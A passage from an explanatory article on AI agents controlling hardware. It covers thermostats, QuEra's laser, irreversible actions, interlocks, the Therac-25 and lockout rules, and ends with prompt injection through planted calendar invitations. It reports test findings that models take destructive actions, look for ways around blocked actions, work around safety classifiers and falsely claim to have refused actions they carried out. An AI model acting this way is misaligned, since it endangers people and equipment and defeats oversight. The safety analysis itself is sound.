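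### Leaving the fast loop to an ordinary controller

After that failure, Sadler and colleagues moved image capture into a small separate program that takes a picture every ten minutes and runs without the agent or the internet. The operating system restarts the program if it crashes. The agent checks once a day that everything is working and repairs what it can. The agent was offline for eleven days of a 26-day run, but recording continued.

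The same division works for control tasks. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), which concerns computing resources, explains that a model inside a feedback loop limits how quickly the whole system can react. In its design, the model therefore produces a configuration once per request, and a fast conventional controller then acts on its own. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, also concludes that calls to the model must be infrequent, and describes designs that keep time-critical actions close to the equipment.

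For the drying box, the conventional controller is the thermostat behind `set_temperature`. To hold 30 °C, it repeatedly closes the relay for about 44 seconds and opens it for about 400. It does this without the agent, so the box will still be at 30 °C if the agent is offline for a week.

The same idea works for making Penkov's mirrors, which requires precise timing. Each mirror is a stack of alternating ruthenium and carbon layers, and each pair of layers must be within about 0.1 nanometres of its intended thickness. Ruthenium builds up at 0.047 nanometres a second, so a shutter that closes two seconds late uses up nearly all of that tolerance. A model can easily take that long to respond, and even the Windows computer that runs the machine can't keep time accurately enough. Programmable motor controllers therefore time the shutter, and the agent writes recipes two levels above them in the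 control system.

The drawback of having the agent write a recipe is that it learns less, and later, than if it controlled the hardware directly. An agent acting as a thermostat sees a result each time it switches the relay, but an agent that writes a recipe for making a mirror sees only the finished mirror.

### QuEra's laser

QuEra's work with Claude is the best-documented case of this division. The company's quantum computers control atoms with lasers whose frequency has to stay constant to roughly one part in a trillion. QuEra's *AI Laser Locking for Quantum Computers* describes several adjustable parts that control this frequency. Two optical filters set it coarsely, and a piezo, a component that moves very slightly when its voltage changes, makes fast, fine corrections. A large disturbance can push the laser to a neighbouring stable frequency, where it appears to be locked. Returning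 the controls to their old positions doesn't restore the correct frequency. The operator has to move a coarse control past a threshold, then ease it back to reach the correct frequency, and check the result against an absolute wavelength reference.

This used to require one particular expert, who sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night. According to a QuEra press release (2026), four specialists had also spent two to three weeks writing a recovery script, which handled only the failures they had anticipated. noze reports that the work took several months, and that the script succeeded 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt.

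QuEra then gave Claude operational control of a test rig with about $0.7 million of precision hardware, within safety limits that people had set. noze reports that four fresh instances of Claude worked in a cycle. The first proposed a change to the script, the second wrote it, the third ran the script on the laser and the fourth read the log. After hundreds of cycles, the script had changed from a fixed sequence into a decision tree. For example, if the frequency has barely moved, the script now adjusts only one or two controls.

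The finished script ran in 700 trials covering seven types of fault, with no information about which fault had occurred. It recovered in 695 of them. Most recoveries took less than six seconds and the hardest took 10 to 14, while an expert needs five to ten minutes. The script never falsely reported success, but this depends on the comparison with the wavelength reference, because a laser in the wrong mode looks locked.

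*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* also reports that the laser jumped to a wrong frequency by itself 43 times during the pilot and recovered automatically every time. These unplanned faults are useful evidence because the 700 trials contained only disturbances that the team knew how to create. However, 43 recoveries aren't enough to establish high reliability, since a controller that fails one time in fifty would have a 42% chance of recovering all 43 times.

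No model makes decisions while the recovery program is running. Conventional feedback corrects small drifts, and the program handles jumps within seconds. Claude did its slow reasoning beforehand, while writing the program, when a delay of several minutes only held up work on a test rig.

Tuning the laser is a separate job that the agent still does itself, by changing the settings, measuring the noise and trying again. The laser's own feedback keeps working in the meantime, so a slow agent does no harm. QuEra reports that Claude cut the residual noise by a factor of five. The figure from noze is a factor of ten, but for the error signal that Claude was trying to minimise, so the two figures may describe different quantities. QuEra also compared the result with a specialist's manual tuning, using an instrument that Claude could not influence. The agent's settings matched the specialist's and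 corrected a flaw that the manual tuning had left.

### What the agent still decides

A fast controller follows whatever target it receives, even a wrong one. Penkov's agent calculated its first recipe from the laboratory's calibration data, and the layers came out 20% away from the intended thickness. The recipe passed every check, but its shutter times were wrong, so more precise motor controllers could not have corrected the error. With measurements from finished mirrors, the agent reduced the error to 2.26% and then to 0.79%. Each correction required another run of the machine, which is acceptable for test mirrors but less so for a product or a patient's sample.

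Agents can also revise a target too soon. Two minutes after the owner of the drying box asks for 30 °C, the temperature is still 23 °C. An agent that checks then may conclude that the target is too low and raise it to 45 °C, and the thermostat will heat the box to that temperature. If the box contains the wax parts that soften at 40 °C, the heat will ruin them. The agent needs to know how long the box normally takes to respond and wait at least that long before changing anything. *Large Language Models in the Loop* finds no benchmark that scores whether a control loop remains stable when a language model intervenes in it.

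When the agent also writes the controller, its mistakes take effect at the controller's speed. Researchers at the Duke Quantum Center and QLab, the National Quantum Laboratory, therefore built a safety gate that lets a model write control code for a trapped-ion machine without putting expensive hardware at risk. A mistake can be as simple as failing to handle a disconnected sensor. A popular software library for one common temperature sensor returns −127 °C when the sensor is disconnected, and a thermostat program that closes the relay below 29.5 °C will respond by heating without pause. An agent that read the temperature itself would probably recognise −127 °C as an error, but the program it wrote will keep heating unless it contains a check for that value. Unplugging the sensor during a test would expose the mistake at once. If nobody runs that test, limiting heating to six minutes in twenty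 still keeps the box below 54 °C, as long as that limit is in separate firmware that the agent cannot rewrite.

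## Physical actions that cannot be undone

A physical action is irreversible if no command available to the agent can restore a situation as good as the one before. For example, opening a relay stops a heater but does not repair filament that has already deformed. Irreversibility depends on the effect of the command rather than on the actuator, since nearly every switch, motor and valve can return to its earlier position. It also depends partly on what the agent can do. A person can replace a blown fuse in a minute, but an agent that has only `set_pin` cannot.

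| Kind of irreversible effect | Examples | Why no command restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or released energy | A burned hand, a fire, gas escaping from a valve | The energy has already done its work |
| Consumed or altered material | Deformed filament, a used-up sample | The original material no longer exists |
| Worn or broken equipment | Relay contacts stuck together, a burned-out motor | The machine needs a new part |
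| Lost device state | Overwritten firmware or calibration data | No copy exists, or the device cannot receive it |

A backup can often restore lost device state. But if an agent installs faulty firmware on the drying box, the new firmware may be unable to accept updates, and somebody then has to connect a cable to replace it. Some changes to a chip can't be undone even with a cable. For example, ESP32 microcontrollers have eFuses, bits that hold security settings and other data, which software can set once but never clear.

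Many actions are reversible only if somebody notices in time. When an agent leaves the relay closed at 30 °C, opening it saves the filament only within the next 27 minutes. The time available may be a few seconds when liquid is running towards a circuit board, or many hours when a full freezer has no power.

Sensor readings may return to normal even after material has been permanently damaged. If a laboratory freezer loses power for a long weekend and an agent switches it back on, the display will eventually show −80 °C again, but the samples will have thawed and refrozen. An agent that checks only the current temperature will find nothing wrong, so the device should also record the highest temperature since the last check.

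### Trial and error

Coding agents work largely by trial and error and restore a backup if everything goes wrong, but hardware often has no backup, as was the case with Genentech's foaming well.

A small change to the earlier retry calculation shows the difference. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, does permanent damage with probability $d$, and otherwise fails harmlessly. If the agent keeps trying until it either succeeds or ruins the piece, the chance of ruin is

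$$\frac{d}{p+d}.$$

If each attempt has a chance $p = 0.85$ of succeeding and $d = 0.03$ of ruining the piece, retrying raises the success rate from 85% to nearly 97% and the chance of ruin from 3% to 3.4%. Over a hundred such tasks, the agent has a 97% chance of ruining at least one piece. Better checks after each attempt would not help much, because they detect damage only after it has happened.

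Interrupted actions pose another problem, because it may be unclear whether the damage has already happened. Most software would try the action again. Li and colleagues describe how ROSClaw, an open-source robot runtime, handles a restart in the middle of a physical action. According to its documentation, ROSClaw records the outcome as unknown, does not repeat the action, requests an emergency stop and waits for an operator to review the situation.

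Zhu and Cai found that evidence of agents recovering from mistakes was often incomplete or came only from settings that the researchers could reset, whereas physical systems are subject to wear and consequences that cannot always be reversed. An agent that breaks something and then restores it may also get full marks on a test that checks only the final state.

### Valid commands that add up to damage

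A relay wears a little each time it switches, because a small arc between the contacts burns away some of the metal. Omron's datasheet for the G5LE, a common relay of the size found on hobby boards, gives a minimum life of 100,000 operations at the rated load, against 10 million with no load. At one operation a second, the relay reaches that rating in

$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{s}}{3{,}600\ \text{s/h}} \approx 28\ \text{hours}.$$

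The thermostat described earlier closes the relay once every 444 seconds and would take about 17 months. (The heater's 2.2 A is well below this relay's limit, so the contacts might outlast the rating in both cases.)

A language model is usually too slow to switch a relay every second, but it can write a program that does. If the owner asks for the steadiest possible temperature, the program might close the relay for a tenth of every second. This supplies an average of 50 W, exactly what the box needs at 30 °C, so the temperature hardly moves, and the program stays well within the limit of six minutes of heating in any twenty. The controller performs excellently on every measure available to the agent, but it uses up the relay's rated life in little more than a day. Worn contacts can weld together, which leaves the heater on regardless of what the software does.

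Each command in that sequence is acceptable on its own, so a check that tests one command at a time will pass all of them. The check has to keep a record of how often and how recently the relay has switched. If the firmware holds the relay in each position for at least 30 seconds, 100,000 operations take at least 69 days.

Memory wears out in a similar way. The ATmega328P, the microcontroller on the Arduino Uno hobby board, has a small memory for settings that must survive a power cut, which its datasheet rates for 100,000 writes. If `set_temperature` saves the target on every call and an agent repeats the same target every ten seconds, the memory reaches that limit in under twelve days. After that, the box may start up with a corrupted target. Firmware that writes only when the value changes avoids nearly all of this wear, but the agent cannot tell from the tool's definition whether the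 firmware does this.

The time between commands to a compressor can matter more than the number of commands. After a refrigerator's compressor stops, the pressure in the cooling circuit takes several minutes to even out. If the motor restarts before then, it has to work against that pressure and may stall and overheat. An agent could cause this with two ordinary commands, by switching a refrigerator off and immediately on again to clear an error, as it might restart a program.

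In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by sending switching commands to the equipment that connected it to an electrical grid. The resulting mechanical stress made the 27-ton machine shake, shed parts and pour out smoke. It was wrecked in about three minutes, including time the researchers spent inspecting the damage. Andy Greenberg recounts the experiment, known as the Aurora Generator Test, in *How 30 Lines of Code Blew Up a 27-Ton Generator* (2020). The test shows that permission to operate a switch can be enough to destroy the equipment it connects. It does not show how often an agent might do this by accident, because the researchers chose the commands in order to destroy the machine.

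### Whether models avoid destructive actions

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for destructive behaviour, mainly with files, servers and office software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes a test in which the model has to finish a difficult task without overwriting the user's changes and data. The testers place this material where the model is likely to run into it.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided it and completed the task correctly |
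|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, still failed to protect the data in about one task in six. Luna, the cheapest and fastest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed in more than one in four. This is a concern for hardware because someone who wants an agent to check a drying box every few minutes has good reason to choose a cheap, fast model.

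OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports better results. OpenAI tested models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Sol took destructive actions in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. When the models also had a written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for all four models in the comparison. Even with the policy, Sol disrupted a service in 1.0% of cases and Astra in 0.3%. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

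The same card reports how models respond when an action is blocked, for example by an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its other safeguards. Even so, 19% is high for an agent connected to machinery. There, a blocked action may mean that a guard is open, and a generic tool such as `set_pin` often provides another way to start the motor.

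For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic took transcripts of real sessions with its coding agent that contained destructive actions and had models continue from a point partway through. *Claude Code*, a third-party summary of the results, puts the rate of destructive actions at 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and somewhere between 15% and 25% for Mythos Preview. Because the testers selected transcripts that contained such actions, everyday rates should be much lower. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7.

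A model may recognise that an action is destructive and still take it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes still acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goal, and that analyses of its internal activity indicate it is aware at the time that the action is transgressive. Clearer warnings about the hardware would do little in such cases. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the newer model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. Anthropic's monitoring still caught it working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, though all problems of this kind together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses.

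*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, describes agents that carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused it. Such an agent could close the relay that switches on the drying box's heater, then tell the owner that it had declined to turn the heater on.

Models are weakest where the irreversible step looks harmless. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests agents in 60 puzzle worlds where they may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever an agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record makes permanent the fact it needs to change. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the much older GPT-4o-mini read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did. The first three solved the puzzles optimally when reading had no such effect, so the puzzles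 were not too hard for them.

A one-sentence reminder in the rules reduced those three models' trap reads by a third to a half, and putting the same reminder on every record eliminated most of them. A microscope whose laser bleaches the sample has the same structure as the time-travel scenario, though the settings are very different. Zhang's result suggests that the microscope's owner should put the warning in the description of each tool that switches on the laser, as well as in the general instructions.

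The results on files and servers apply only partly to hardware. Asking before a risky step, accepting a refusal and reporting honestly are general habits, and progress on them should help with any device. Recognising a risky step is harder with hardware. In a file system, the danger is usually clear from the command, as with "delete" or "overwrite". It is not clear from "set pin 5 high", which is the same command whether the relay has switched ten times or 100,000 times.

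Software tests also usually count doing nothing as safe, but doing nothing while the relay is closed ruins the filament. OpenAI made sure that every workplace task had a safe way to complete it, but a task on real equipment may have none. A low error rate on files is therefore an optimistic estimate of the error rate on hardware.

### Dry runs and simulation

If a model cannot reliably recognise an irreversible step, it can preview the step instead. Yang builds this into the protocol for small devices. One bit in the message marks it as a dry run, and the device passes the message to the same function that would handle the real command. The function returns a predicted result and changes nothing. The software between the model and the device encourages a dry run before actions such as unlocking a door or starting a motor. This can catch a wrong unit or a wrong target before the device acts,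 but only if someone has written a prediction for that function.

The prediction covers only what its author modelled. Suppose the drying box's firmware predicts temperatures with the equation given at the beginning, and the owner then insulates the box to save electricity. The box now loses 2.5 W per degree instead of 5 W, but nobody updates the firmware.

| Command | Predicted temperature | Actual temperature |
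|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of heating from 30 °C | 36.5 °C | 37.0 °C |
| Six minutes in every twenty, for hours | at most 53 °C | up to 83 °C |

A dry run of one five-minute command is wrong by half a degree, which could easily be blamed on the sensor. The error grows over many commands, and if the agent uses its full heating allowance, the box passes 60 °C after a little over two hours. The heating limit doesn't prevent this because it was calculated from the same outdated equation as the prediction. Comparing predictions with measurements over a longer period would reveal the problem, since they already differ by 3 degrees after 46 minutes.

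Simulation can preview a whole program rather than a single command, and the safety gate for trapped-ion machines also relies on it. It can reveal a collision between two robot arms or a thermostat that never switches off. But it would not reveal the problem with the program that switches the relay every second unless the simulated relay wears out. Few simulations include worn contacts, loose sensors or foam, and people who knew to include these hazards would probably have guarded against them already.

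Laboratories can also rehearse on the real machine with water or empty plates. This includes the effects of friction, delays and other physics without anyone having to model them. But plain water hardly foams, so rehearsing with it would not have exposed the problem in Genentech's well. A trial with a small amount of the real material comes closest to the real run, but it uses up that material.

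## Physical interlocks and what happens without them

If a heater's relay contacts stick together, dry runs, firmware limits and a cautious model cannot stop the heater, but an interlock can because it cuts the power directly.

### How an interlock works

A microwave oven has a physical interlock on its door. Opening the door also opens switches in the power circuit, which cuts power to the part that generates the microwaves, regardless of what the oven's control chip is doing.

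An interlock must not need the controller's consent, because the controller may be the part that has failed. In practice this comes down to wiring. Suppose a machine has a switch under its lid. If the switch connects only to an input pin on a microcontroller, the firmware has to read the pin and decide to stop the motor, so a crash or a programming error removes the protection. If the motor's current flows through the switch, opening the lid stops the motor even when the microcontroller has crashed. (A small switch can't carry the current of a large motor, so it usually cuts the supply to a contactor, a heavy-duty relay, which then opens.)

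Engineers normally wire these switches so that current flows through them during normal operation. A broken wire or a loose plug then stops the machine, which is inconvenient but safe. If the switch had to close to stop the motor, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody needed the switch.

An interlock can also keep two things from happening at the same time. A motorised window shutter often has one relay for up and another for down, and switching on both can destroy the motor. ESPHome, a popular firmware for home automation, has a setting meant to keep two relays from being on at once. Its documentation page *GPIO Switch* warns that a software bug could still activate both, and strongly recommends a hardware interlock such as a changeover relay, whose single moving contact can touch the "up" terminal or the "down" terminal but not both.

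### What common devices sense and miss

| Device | What it senses | What it cuts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal cut-off | Its own temperature | The heater's current | It sits too far from the heat, or its rating is too high |
| Fuse | Too much current | The whole circuit | Somebody fits a larger one |
| Limit switch | A moving part at the end of its travel | The motor, in that direction | Its lever bends, or the part misses it |
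| Float switch | Liquid level | The pump or inlet valve | The float jams |
| Guard switch | An open door or cover | The motor or laser | Somebody tapes it shut |
| Emergency stop | A person pressing a button | Power to the moving parts | Nobody is there to press it |

A fuse protects the drying box's wiring from a short circuit but doesn't prevent overheating. The heater draws about 2.2 A whether the box is at 30 °C or 119 °C, so a 3 A fuse would stay intact while the filament melted.

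A device that rarely has to act can be broken for a long time before anyone notices. On 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, a report by British regulators, staff monitored the level with a gauge, and an independent high-level switch was meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge stuck, the switch did not work, and the tank overflowed. The vapour exploded the next morning and injured more than 40 people. The gauge system could also raise an alarm when the level did not move as planned, but a paper hosted by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that this alarm was not set up correctly for the tank and that the operators had not been using it properly.

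Testing such a switch can disable it. *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that operators test this type by raising a lever to simulate a full tank, then must lock the lever back in place with a special padlock. Without the padlock, the switch may not work in normal use, even though it appears to work when tested. A good test therefore recreates the hazard as closely as possible. For a thermal cut-off, that means warming it with a hair dryer and checking that the heater's current stops.

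### Emergency stops

An emergency stop is usually a large red button. The *Safety Functions Table* from Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the drive power immediately. Category 1 brings the arm to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 halts the arm but leaves the power on. Only categories 0 and 1 are acceptable for an emergency stop, and the company's own button triggers category 1.

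The company warns customers not to rely on the button for routine protection, because a person has to press it. People often want an agent to run equipment overnight, when nobody may be there to do so. A door switch or a light curtain can trigger a protective stop with nobody present. On these robots, a protective stop is a category 2 stop, and it does not affect the outputs that power the tool on the end of the arm. If an agent has switched on a heated tool there, opening the door stops the arm but leaves the heater on.

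The same robots limit speed, force and position in a safety controller separate from the normal program. These limits are software, and one of them, the maximum torque at each joint, is a factory setting that customers can't change. Software can therefore do an interlock's job, but the manufacturer built this software for that purpose and publishes a failure rate for it. An `emergency_stop` tool on an agent's server is also useful, but it works only while the server and everything behind it are working.

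### Five layers around the heater

The owner of the drying box could protect its contents in five places. The simplest protection is an instruction to the agent, such as "never heat above 45 °C". It costs nothing and helps the agent plan, but it works only if the agent remembers and follows it.

The same sentence could go in the tool's description, so that it is in context whenever the model might use the tool, but it still would not prevent anything by itself.

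A driver can enforce the limit by rejecting any target above 45 °C. However, a coding agent often runs on the same computer as the driver, so it may be able to edit the driver's file or bypass the driver and write directly to the serial port. Even an agent with no bad intentions might raise the limit, because that is an obvious solution if the owner asks it to fix an "out of range" error.

Firmware on the microcontroller can hold the temperature and cap the heating time, even if the computer crashes. It does not protect against an agent that can install new firmware. The owner can switch off wireless updates and power the board through a cable without data wires, so that only a person standing at the box can reprogram it.

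Firmware also has no effect before it starts. ESPHome's documentation warns that when a chip resets, internal resistors may pull a relay's pin high before the firmware runs. The pin normally stays high for only a fraction of a second, and a full second of heating would warm the drying box by only 0.025 degrees. But a fraction of a second is long enough to release a door lock, and if the firmware is missing or corrupted, the heater could stay on indefinitely. On a relay board that switches on when the pin goes high, a resistor from the pin to ground keeps the relay open if it is strong enough to overcome the internal one.

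The last layer is a thermal cut-off in the power line between the plug and the relay. It opens when it gets hot, and no message or program can close it again.

| Layer | Agent ignores the limit | Agent edits the driver | Agent rewrites the firmware | Pin floats at start-up | Relay contacts weld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Tool description | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
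| Driver | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Firmware | holds | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| Thermal cut-off | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |

The cut-off also works if the temperature sensor has come loose, or if somebody has insulated the box and made the firmware's heating limit too generous. But the owner has to choose it carefully, because many cheap cut-offs close again when they cool. Suppose one opens at 55 °C and closes at 40 °C, and the relay welds shut. The box then heats for 14 minutes, cools for 37, and repeats the cycle. The filament survives, and temperatures in that range look plausible for a box with a target of 45 °C, so the owner may not notice the broken relay. A cut-off rated for 10,000 operations would reach that number in just under a year, after which its own contacts might weld. A type that stays open until a person resets it would reveal the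 problem on the first day.

The instruction and the tool description only state a limit, the driver and the firmware enforce it in software, and the cut-off is built into the wiring. Anthropic does not specify how the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) enforces its limits, but QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) states that MHS enforces a device's bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. That would stop a mistaken model, but the enforcement could still depend on a driver, which cannot open a relay whose contacts have welded shut.

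Software limits can work well when a mistake is easy to reverse. While tuning QuEra's laser, Claude tried roughly 12,500 combinations of settings. Some made the laser lose its lock, and the system detected and reversed each loss. None made the laser jump to a wrong frequency.

### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing physical interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government records.

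The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a fairly weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam about 100 times as strong hit a target and passed through a thick filter. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode, so firing the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position was extremely dangerous.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of what they had done. The company's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without explaining the number.

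Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A typical single treatment is around 200 rads. In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time.

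The screen then showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription, because the beam had overwhelmed the radiation sensors. The software treated the fault as minor and only paused the treatment. The operator was used to such messages and pressed P to proceed. The beam hit the patient again as he was getting up to find help, and he died five months later. Within three weeks of the accident, the same error gave another patient at the clinic a fatal overdose.

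The Therac-20 is a good comparison because it contained the same software error that killed patients in Texas, but its protective circuits kept the beam off when the error occurred. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. The students edited the settings in odd ways, and some of those sequences triggered the error.

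AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, repeatedly believed it had found the cause of the machine's overdoses. After an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, it blamed a small position switch and claimed that its repair made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. An outside consultant recommended an independent sensor for the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. Another accident in January 1987 involved a different software error. The US Food and Drug Administration then concluded that software alone could not ensure safety. The final corrections included an independent turntable sensor and a circuit that shuts the beam off after a single dangerous pulse.

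One of Leveson and Turner's lessons is "not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control", though they warn against blaming any one cause and also criticise AECL's testing and its response to complaints. Decades later, Leveson observes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups manufacturers still use.

### Why "off" is not isolation

A person who reaches into a machine needs more than a message from the agent that the power is off. The agent may restart the machine because someone else requests it or because a delayed command arrives. *Industrial Robots and Robot System Safety*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, describes a case in which a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch while a worker was servicing a robot, and the robot's arm struck the worker's hand.

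US employers have to follow a procedure called lockout/tagout when an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could injure someone servicing a machine. Under OSHA's rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), the worker has to physically block the energy with an energy isolating device, such as a manual circuit breaker, a disconnect switch or a valve in a pipe. The worker then fits a lock that carries their name, and nobody can restore the power until the lock comes off. The rule excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control circuit devices from its definition of energy isolating devices. According to *Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, pressing an emergency stop doesn't normally satisfy the rule either.

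Where a lock isn't possible, the rule allows a tag with a warning such as "Do Not Operate". It also requires employers to teach workers that a tag provides no physical restraint and may create a false sense of security. Telling an agent "don't start the machine, I'm working on it" offers at most the protection of a tag, because the instruction doesn't physically prevent the agent from starting the machine.

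The rule also applies to systems that are better engineered than most agents' tools. In 2007, the chewing gum company Wrigley asked OSHA about a PLC that cut the power with two contactors in series, so that if one welded shut, the other would still disconnect the machine. OSHA (2008) replied that this was still not isolation, and named component failure, program errors and electrical surges among the hazards. The agency would accept such a system only for minor, routine servicing during production, and only if the employer could show through a hazard analysis that it effectively protected workers.

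A small device is easy to isolate from power. OSHA's lockout/tagout standard exempts plug-in equipment if unplugging it controls the hazard and the person doing the work keeps sole control of the plug. The standard doesn't apply to a drying box at home, but anyone changing its heater should still unplug the box, keep control of the plug, and let the heater cool before starting.

### Why agent projects often lack interlocks

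Most devices that people connect to agents were safe enough when a person or a fixed program controlled them. The maker of a laboratory hotplate can assume that somebody will smell burning, and a programmer can leave dangerous commands out of a fixed program. Neither safeguard remains when an agent has a tool that can send any command, but the device still works at first, so nothing prompts the owner to add an interlock.

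A common circuit for driving a motor in both directions uses four transistors, two on each side. Turning on both transistors on the same side short-circuits the power supply, which happens in 7 of the 16 possible combinations. A fixed program uses only four or five combinations, all of them safe, and can run for years on a circuit without any protection. An agent that can switch each transistor separately may cause a short circuit while working out how the motor turns. If a driver chip accepted only "forward", "reverse", "brake" and "off", the agent could not request a short circuit.

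Borger's students tried sequences on the Therac-20 that experienced operators never used, and an agent may do this on a much larger scale. QuEra values its agent partly because it explored failures that no human team would have had time to list. Such broad exploration helps an agent find better laser settings, but on a machine without interlocks it also makes the agent more likely to find a dangerous combination.

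OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan which found that many robot accidents happened during programming, testing, setup or repair rather than normal operation. During this work, a person may be within the robot's reach with the safeguards switched off. An agent that learns a machine by continually writing and testing new programs prolongs this phase, possibly for as long as the project lasts.

### Cost, nuisance trips and context

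Interlocks take money and time to install. A thermal cut-off for the drying box costs a few dollars, but adding guard switches to a laboratory full of instruments is a serious project. In response to an earlier OSHA proposal, the US Chamber of Commerce similarly called lockout "expensive, inflexible and time-consuming" and pointed to highly reliable modern control circuits, according to *Rethinking Traditional LOTO* in the electrical trade magazine EC&M.

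OSHA has taken this argument seriously enough to ask, in a request for information (OSHA, 2019), when control circuits might protect workers adequately and how robots affect the question. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reports that the agency planned to propose a modernised rule by November 2026, which would probably cover computer-based controls. Even a more permissive rule would only weakly support relying on an agent, because the case for modern control circuits rests on fixed, tested designs, and an agent is neither fixed nor fully testable.

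Another objection is that interlocks stop machines unnecessarily and people then bypass them. This could easily happen with the drying box. If the cut-off is rated at 55 °C with a tolerance of 5 degrees, it may open at 50 °C, which the air near the heater can reach while the rest of the box is at a permitted 45 °C. After the third interruption, the owner may bridge the cut-off with wire. Moving the cut-off or lowering the maximum target to 40 °C is a better remedy. False alarms from software also do harm. A therapist at one Therac-25 clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and operators learned to press P without investigating.

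The hardest objection to answer is that many hazards depend on context. A pump can deliver the right dose into the wrong vessel without triggering any limit switch or fuse. The drying box's cut-off won't protect the wax parts either, because they soften well below the temperature at which the cut-off opens. Designers can sometimes build the context into the hardware, for example by giving incompatible chemicals connectors that don't fit each other, or by loading a pump with no more liquid than the smallest vessel can safely take.

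They can also reduce the energy available. With a 150 W heater instead of 500 W, the drying box would level off at 50 °C, however long the relay stayed closed. Warming it from 20 °C to 30 °C would take 27 minutes instead of 7. If somebody insulated the box and halved its heat loss, the limit would rise to 80 °C, so the cut-off would still be worth having. The wax parts would melt in either case, unless the owner told the agent about them or chose an even smaller heater.

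## Commands planted by attackers

Hazardous commands can come from attackers as well as from mistakes. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password or any access to the device.

### How planted text becomes a command

A language model receives the owner's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls together as text, and it infers from the wording which parts to act on. An ordinary calendar program, by contrast, stores the title of an appointment as data and never tries to carry it out. Developers can label outside material and train models to distrust it. This helps, but the distrust is learned and can fail.

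Suppose the owner of the drying box asks the agent to find the filament supplier's email and dry the filament as it recommends. The agent has to read and act on text written by someone else. If an attacker has sent an email that looks relevant, the agent may read that too, treat part of it as an instruction, and write a tool call, which the server carries out like any other.

Attackers can plant commands in web pages and shared documents, and also in sources that most people wouldn't think of as messages. Logs often record text that strangers supplied, such as the name of a visitor's phone. An agent that reads a log to find out why a heater stopped will read those names too. Agents also read the natural-language tags in the Model Hardware Standard, so anyone who can edit a device's tags may be able to influence every agent that uses the device.

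An attacker can keep trying. If a model ignores planted instructions 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also rewrite a message that failed, so a low attack success rate in a test with fixed messages is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

### The poisoned calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) gave the best-known demonstration with physical devices in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They attacked three assistants based on Google's Gemini models: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. For the smart-home attacks, they planted commands in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title, and later in the conversation it opened the windows, switched on a boiler or turned on the lights.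 The researchers used only their own accounts and surroundings.

An attacker needed little more than a laptop and the victim's email address. Some people's calendar settings block invitations from unknown senders, but a colleague or former partner could still send one.

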